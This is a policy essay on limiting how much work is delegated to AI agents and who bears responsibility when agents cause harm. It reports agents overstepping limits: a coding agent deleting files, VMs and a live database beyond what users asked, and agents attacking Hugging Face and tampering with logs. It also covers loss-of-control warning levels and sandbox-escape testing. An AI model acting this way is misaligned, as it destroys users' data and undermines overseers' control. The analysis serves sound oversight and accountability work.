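A company could also commit to respond to a trend. For example, it might stop giving agents new permissions after any quarter in which people spent less time reviewing each change and the number of serious defects reaching live systems rose. The company would not have to choose an ideal level of automation. This approach also suits the oversight gap, because a company can tell only whether the gap is widening or narrowing. But a company that started with poor oversight could keep the commitment without improving it.

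### Warning levels

Another way to set thresholds is to wait for signs of trouble. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for, including deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. They define five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

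| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no warning signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
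| 5 | Controls and corrective measures fail, with harm on a large scale |

The levels are easy to explain to a minister, and they rest on what AI systems have done rather than on a forecast. But they can be hard to apply. The break-in at Hugging Face might count as level 2, because it was an isolated incident, or as level 4, because the agents attacked a real company and some of them tried to tamper with logs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote before that incident and take no position on the current level.

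The levels also don't measure delegation, though they depend on it. Suppose a model tries to get around a restriction once in every million jobs. At a million jobs a month, there is about one incident, which looks isolated. If the model were given a hundred million jobs a month, there would be about a hundred incidents, and the warning level would rise even though the model hadn't changed. People tracking delegation could have predicted that rise.

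The main weakness is timing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by level 4 the systems responsible may already be in use at scale and may act too fast for people to contain them. Reaching a level also does not automatically restrict what agents may do. The scheme seems more useful for helping a government judge how worried to be than for helping a company decide when to stop.

### A wait before new models do research

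A direct limit on delegation can come before an incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes one for AI companies. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes a general pause but wants a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The plan, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), would require a company with a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

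Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It applies to each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, and the 14 days start when training ends.

Critics think both periods are too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Both sets of estimates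 come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer almost indescribably inadequate and thinks companies need to stop, not slow down.

Lifland still considers the wait a promising type of limit. In the same modelling, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress delays the automation of research by about two weeks, while postponing one large training run by six weeks delays it by only two or three days. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the wait applies repeatedly and the postponement happens once. But it suggests that restricting what a company's best model may do can matter more than briefly restricting what the company trains.

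A wait is also easier to check than a percentage. An auditor needs to know when training ended and when the model first worked on research, and METR has already obtained similar dates at Anthropic. But a company might get around the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones, none of them "significantly greater", or by using a model for research before its training officially ends. The wait also ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned to oversee the model, whereas the pause after a failed comprehension audit lasts until the team can explain its work.

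### Combining capability and delegation

Amodei's rule already combines two measures, because a gain in capability triggers a limit on use. A deployer could do the same with its own agents. The grid below uses invented numbers to show how. The capability score is the share of tests in which a model escapes from a closed environment, and the delegation measure is the share of consequential actions that nobody checks.

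| | 5% of consequential actions unchecked | 60% of consequential actions unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Model escapes in 1% of tests | Continue | Continue only with work that people can undo |
| Model escapes in 40% of tests | Strengthen containment before giving the agent more work | Halt until containment and review improve |

A rule based only on capability, with a limit of 10%, would allow both deployments in the top row to continue unchanged, despite the danger of ordinary mistakes in the one where most actions go unchecked. A rule based only on delegation, with a limit of 20%, would allow the model that often escapes to continue where few of its actions go unchecked, but a low unchecked share offers little protection if the agent can get around the checks. The delegation rule would also halt the weaker model's unchecked work, even where people could easily undo any mistake.

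The grid is only as reliable as its figure for unchecked actions, which can be too low if reviewers click "approve" without checking carefully. Suppose people review 95% of an agent's consequential actions, which puts the deployment in the left-hand column. If an assessor plants errors among those actions and the reviewers catch only half, then about 52% of all serious errors would get through, including those in the actions nobody reviews. On that evidence, the deployment belongs much nearer the right-hand column, and the deployer should set its limits accordingly.

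## Whether this moves responsibility away from developers

Limits like these leave the decision to the deployer. One objection is that if the risk from agents depends on what users choose to allow, the company that trained the model can blame its customers when something goes wrong.

The developer makes many decisions before a customer makes any. It trains the model, and that training shapes any tendency to do more than people ask. It sets the defaults, decides how often the product stops for approval, and makes it easy to switch approvals off. It also advertises the agent's ability to work alone for hours. When the agent deletes a customer's files, the developer can produce a log showing that the customer turned on auto-approve, and better measurements of granted autonomy strengthen this evidence. The word "granted" itself suggests that the customer made a free choice. The developer often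 holds the records and can choose which to publish.

Developers may also encourage the delegation they later cite. For example, Anthropic's conclusion that there was a deployment overhang might reasonably lead a customer to give Anthropic's models more autonomy. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar mixed message from Tesla. In 2015, Elon Musk said the company's steering software was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but that they must keep them on it. Tesla also proposed having the driver approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal, which could let Tesla sell the automation while the driver remained responsible.

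The objection mixes up who caused a harm, who could best have prevented it, and who should pay for it. If a thief takes a car whose owner left the keys inside, the thief caused the loss, the owner could easily have prevented it, and an insurer may pay. Records of how much autonomy an agent was given are mainly evidence about who could have prevented a harm. A developer that uses them to prove that the customer caused the harm, or should pay for it, is claiming more than the records show.

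Figures on how much autonomy users give agents are only part of the evidence about who should prevent harm. Suppose 20,000 people run a coding agent without safeguards, and each year ten of them lose data worth $50,000 each. If every user spent an hour, worth $50, setting up a closed environment, they would spend $1 million to prevent $500,000 of losses. If the developer could prevent the same losses by spending $200,000 to add a check on deletion commands, the developer should add it. But if the developer hasn't, a user with a $1 million database should still spend the hour, because a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the database is an expected loss of $500.

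### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, cooling water drained away, and the operators made things worse by shutting off emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in one important tank, so the operators relied on another reading that was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

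Safety standards can contribute to this kind of blame. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They misread the situation, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. By that standard, the autopilot had worked correctly, so only the pilots could have failed. Yet Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems.

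A test of whether people can intervene in an agent's work could have the same flaw. If the agent passes by sending an alert in time, whatever happens next looks like the worker's fault.

Suppose an employee oversees 50 agents, and each asks for approval six times an hour. That makes 300 requests an hour, or 12 seconds for each. If it takes two minutes to understand a request, the employee can properly consider only 30 of them. When an agent deletes the wrong records, the log will show the employee's name beside the approval. Unless someone also recorded the workload, it won't show that the company gave the employee ten times as many requests as one person could consider.

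Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often this happens. She writes about how the public assigns blame, mostly in the United States, not about legal liability. The people in her cases sometimes made real mistakes. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the safety driver may have been watching a video, although the software had also failed to recognise the victim as a person and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking.

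People sometimes blame the machine, as the press did in the 1980s when it attributed massive overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to computer error. Elish points out that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Detailed records of what an agent did could therefore protect workers, if investigators read them before the public decides who is to blame.

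### Replies to the objection

Measuring a choice doesn't assign blame for it. Researchers count how many drivers wear seat belts, but carmakers must still fit belts that work. Similarly, if a survey found that most experienced users had turned approvals off, a regulator could warn the users or make the developer redesign the product. However, a developer's lawyers may still use the survey against a customer.

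In their February study of usage, Anthropic's researchers describe autonomy as something the model, the user and the product create together, rather than the user's choice alone. A model that asks more questions leaves more decisions to people, even if nobody changes a setting.

Feng and colleagues call autonomy a deliberate design decision by an agent's builder, so the certificates they propose would go to builders. On this view, a high level of autonomy is evidence about the builder's choices. But the builder may be a software vendor that uses another company's model, so this view doesn't always place responsibility on the model's developer.

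When a company deploys its own models internally, it is both developer and deployer, so it has no customer to blame. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the exercise and decided how closely to watch it. Measuring delegation inside such a company makes the company's responsibility clearer, though it might still blame an employee.

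### A coding agent that deleted its users' data

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety testing released with the model on 9 July, disclosed that Sol, the most capable version, went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. OpenAI had both models continue past coding sessions by its own staff from the same point. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to".

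During internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped programs running on them and deleted working folders. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model when it worked as a coding agent, particularly on long jobs.

The day after the release, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Three days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that he had lost his live database. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), Lemos had asked only for sample data to use in testing on his own computer. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up command that emptied the users table. The project had listed the live database's address as the address of its test database.

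Both sides helped cause Lemos's loss. With the right address, the command would have emptied a test database. If the agent had only produced the sample data, the wrong address would have done no harm that day, although anyone who later ran the same clean-up would have caused the same loss.

The other deletions seem to have had more to do with the model. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on the handful of reports the company investigated. Typically, the model tried to redefine the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, so that it could use a temporary folder instead, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

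*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) emphasises what users could have done to prevent the deletions. Vaughan says every reported deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can touch. Sottiaux said only that this was the most common situation. Shumer acknowledged using full access, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026). Codex's default mode blocks network access and changes outside a chosen folder unless the user approves them, so it would probably have stopped both losses, or at least asked first.

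But OpenAI knew why people left the default mode. In April, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that the default mode's restrictions frustrated users, some of whom switched to full access. OpenAI had just introduced an alternative in which a second agent reviews risky actions and work stops for human approval about 200 times less often. By July, therefore, users had a safer option that rarely interrupted them. This makes choosing full access harder to excuse, but OpenAI could also have steered more users towards the safer option before releasing a model it knew was more likely to overreach.

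OpenAI had also removed a precaution. It had given earlier models extra instructions to stop them overwriting users' data, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, while aiming to make the model more autonomous. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that, after the deletions, Sottiaux promised to update the model's standing instructions, guide more users towards safer modes and add safeguards to the surrounding software. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI strengthened its checks on dangerous deletion commands and gave the model more safety training. OpenAI says that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions. The old instructions might not have prevented the deletions, but a developer can reduce such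 a risk for all its users at once, while each user can protect only their own systems.

The system card's warning doesn't transfer much of the responsibility to users. Disclosing the tendency was better than hiding it, but few people read a long technical report before trying a new product, and Shumer's files were gone a day after it appeared. OpenAI's definition also makes it hard to argue that users accepted the risk, because the definition covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't anticipate. To its credit, OpenAI didn't rely on the warning, and said the deletions shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

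Who should pay remains unsettled. Ticong reports that OpenAI's president offered Shumer help, and that another developer recovered his files from backups. An anonymous customer on longform.social reports losing data to Codex in March, before GPT-5.6, and taking formal legal steps. The customer says OpenAI had advertised a built-in sandbox for the Windows version and that the sandbox failed. If that account is right, OpenAI could hardly blame the customer's choice of permissions.

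### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They had spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and Binance's own internal AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blames North Korean hackers.

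The cause is clearer here than in the deletion cases, because the thieves caused the loss deliberately, using Binance's AI tool. A cybersecurity expert told The Jerusalem Post that the theft exposed failures in workplace AI security (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

Binance could probably have done more than any model developer to prevent the loss, because it controlled what its tools could reach. In the Korean newspaper column *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the lawyer 이 (2026) argues that a company adopting an agent is deciding how much of its own authority to delegate. An agent that summarises documents, for example, doesn't need every customer's data or permission to send files to any outside address. The column appeared a day before the reports about Binance's AI tool, so 이 wasn't judging that tool. If the tool ran on a model that outsiders could easily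 trick, the model's developer would share some responsibility, but tight permissions could still have limited the damage.

Blame can also shift down to employees within the deploying company. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed the theft on employees' "vibe coding", which means writing software by telling an AI what you want. Engineers may have been careless, but an engineer whose laptop the thieves had compromised probably hadn't decided how much access that laptop had to the withdrawal system. According to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026), Binance has since rebuilt its systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. These are sensible precautions and don't show that the engineers were at fault.

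Binance restored most of the money without waiting to settle who was to blame. Five days after the theft, its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets, which leaves about $127 million still missing. A company can reasonably compensate its customers first and argue later about how much its suppliers owe.

### How the law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both providers and deployers of AI systems. A "provider" develops a system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. The provider of a high-risk system must manage foreseeable risks, explain the system's limits in its instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and track its performance after sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the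 system, and monitor how it works. If the system appears to present a serious risk, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider.

These roles can change. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. A developer that uses its own high-risk system has the duties of both roles.

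On paper, this is a fairly good defence against moral crumple zones, because a provider can't make up for a badly designed system by pointing to the customer's staff. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify well how much those staff must understand. The high-risk duties haven't begun, and a general coding agent like Codex would usually fall outside them. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do cover such an agent's developer. Under these rules, developers must provide documentation to companies that build on their models, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

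The new state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers. This makes sense for catastrophic risks, because only a few companies train the most advanced models, and those companies know the most about them. A developer can also cause harm before it has any customers. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models, so rules triggered by a public release would not have covered those incidents. Deployers still have duties under ordinary law, including contract and negligence.

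A developer can also use a measure of autonomy to argue that it has fewer duties. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports a watchdog's accusation, which OpenAI rejects, about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that its framework required extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess this. OpenAI's own judgement of the model's capability therefore determined which safeguards the framework required, and no customer's choice was involved. So measuring capability instead of delegation wouldn't stop companies from using measurements to limit their responsibility.

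These laws do little to settle who pays when an ordinary customer loses data. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they weren't negligent. It covers the loss of data only if the data isn't used professionally, so a European engineer in Lemos's position would probably need another legal basis for a claim.

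### Keeping both responsible

Lawmakers, or the parties to a contract, could give each side duties over what it controls. The table applies this idea to coding agents.

| Matter | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Start users in a sandbox, and make full access a deliberate, temporary choice | Record who turns protections off, and why |
| Warnings | Show known dangers in the product when someone turns on full access | Make sure the staff who run the agent see them |
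| Monitoring | Look for the same failure across customers, and fix it | Check consequential actions, and report failures |
| Permissions | Enforce in software the limits that the deployer sets | Keep live data and passwords out of reach unless the job needs them |
| Staffing | Say how much supervision the agent needs | Give supervisors enough time, and the authority to stop work |

Shared duties can fail if each side relies on the other. A developer may train its model less strictly because customers have sandboxes, while customers skip the sandbox because they trust the training. Each side should therefore have to meet its own duties whatever the other does. A user who ignored a clear warning might recover less in damages, but the developer would still have to fix the fault.

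Some failures are also beyond a single deployer's control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A deployer controls less in each setting than in the one before. It would be unfair to hold an electricity supplier fully responsible for a failure that arose between its billing agent and thousands of customers' agents, but the supplier did decide to put its agent in that setting. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it identifies who could act on each risk and where nobody can yet.

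Writers on these duties tend to emphasise either deployers or developers. Vaughan and 이 stress what deployers can control, and 이 adds that a supplier's promise to take responsibility doesn't replace a company's own legal duties. Feng and colleagues focus on those who build agents. Bodkin and colleagues say that whoever directs work inside an AI company and accepts the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. They also cite Hadfield and Clark's proposal for government-licensed private regulators to check that developers comply with the rules. Anthropic wants rules to address whether people can monitor agents and intervene, which concerns both the product and the people using it.

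Elish suggests changing what certificates cover, because testing an autopilot alone misses failures in how the pilot and autopilot work together. For agents, an assessor could plant a harmful request among the 300 that an overseer of 50 agents receives in an hour, then repeat the test with other competent employees. If hardly anyone catches it, the fault probably lies with the company that set the workload or the one that designed the alerts.
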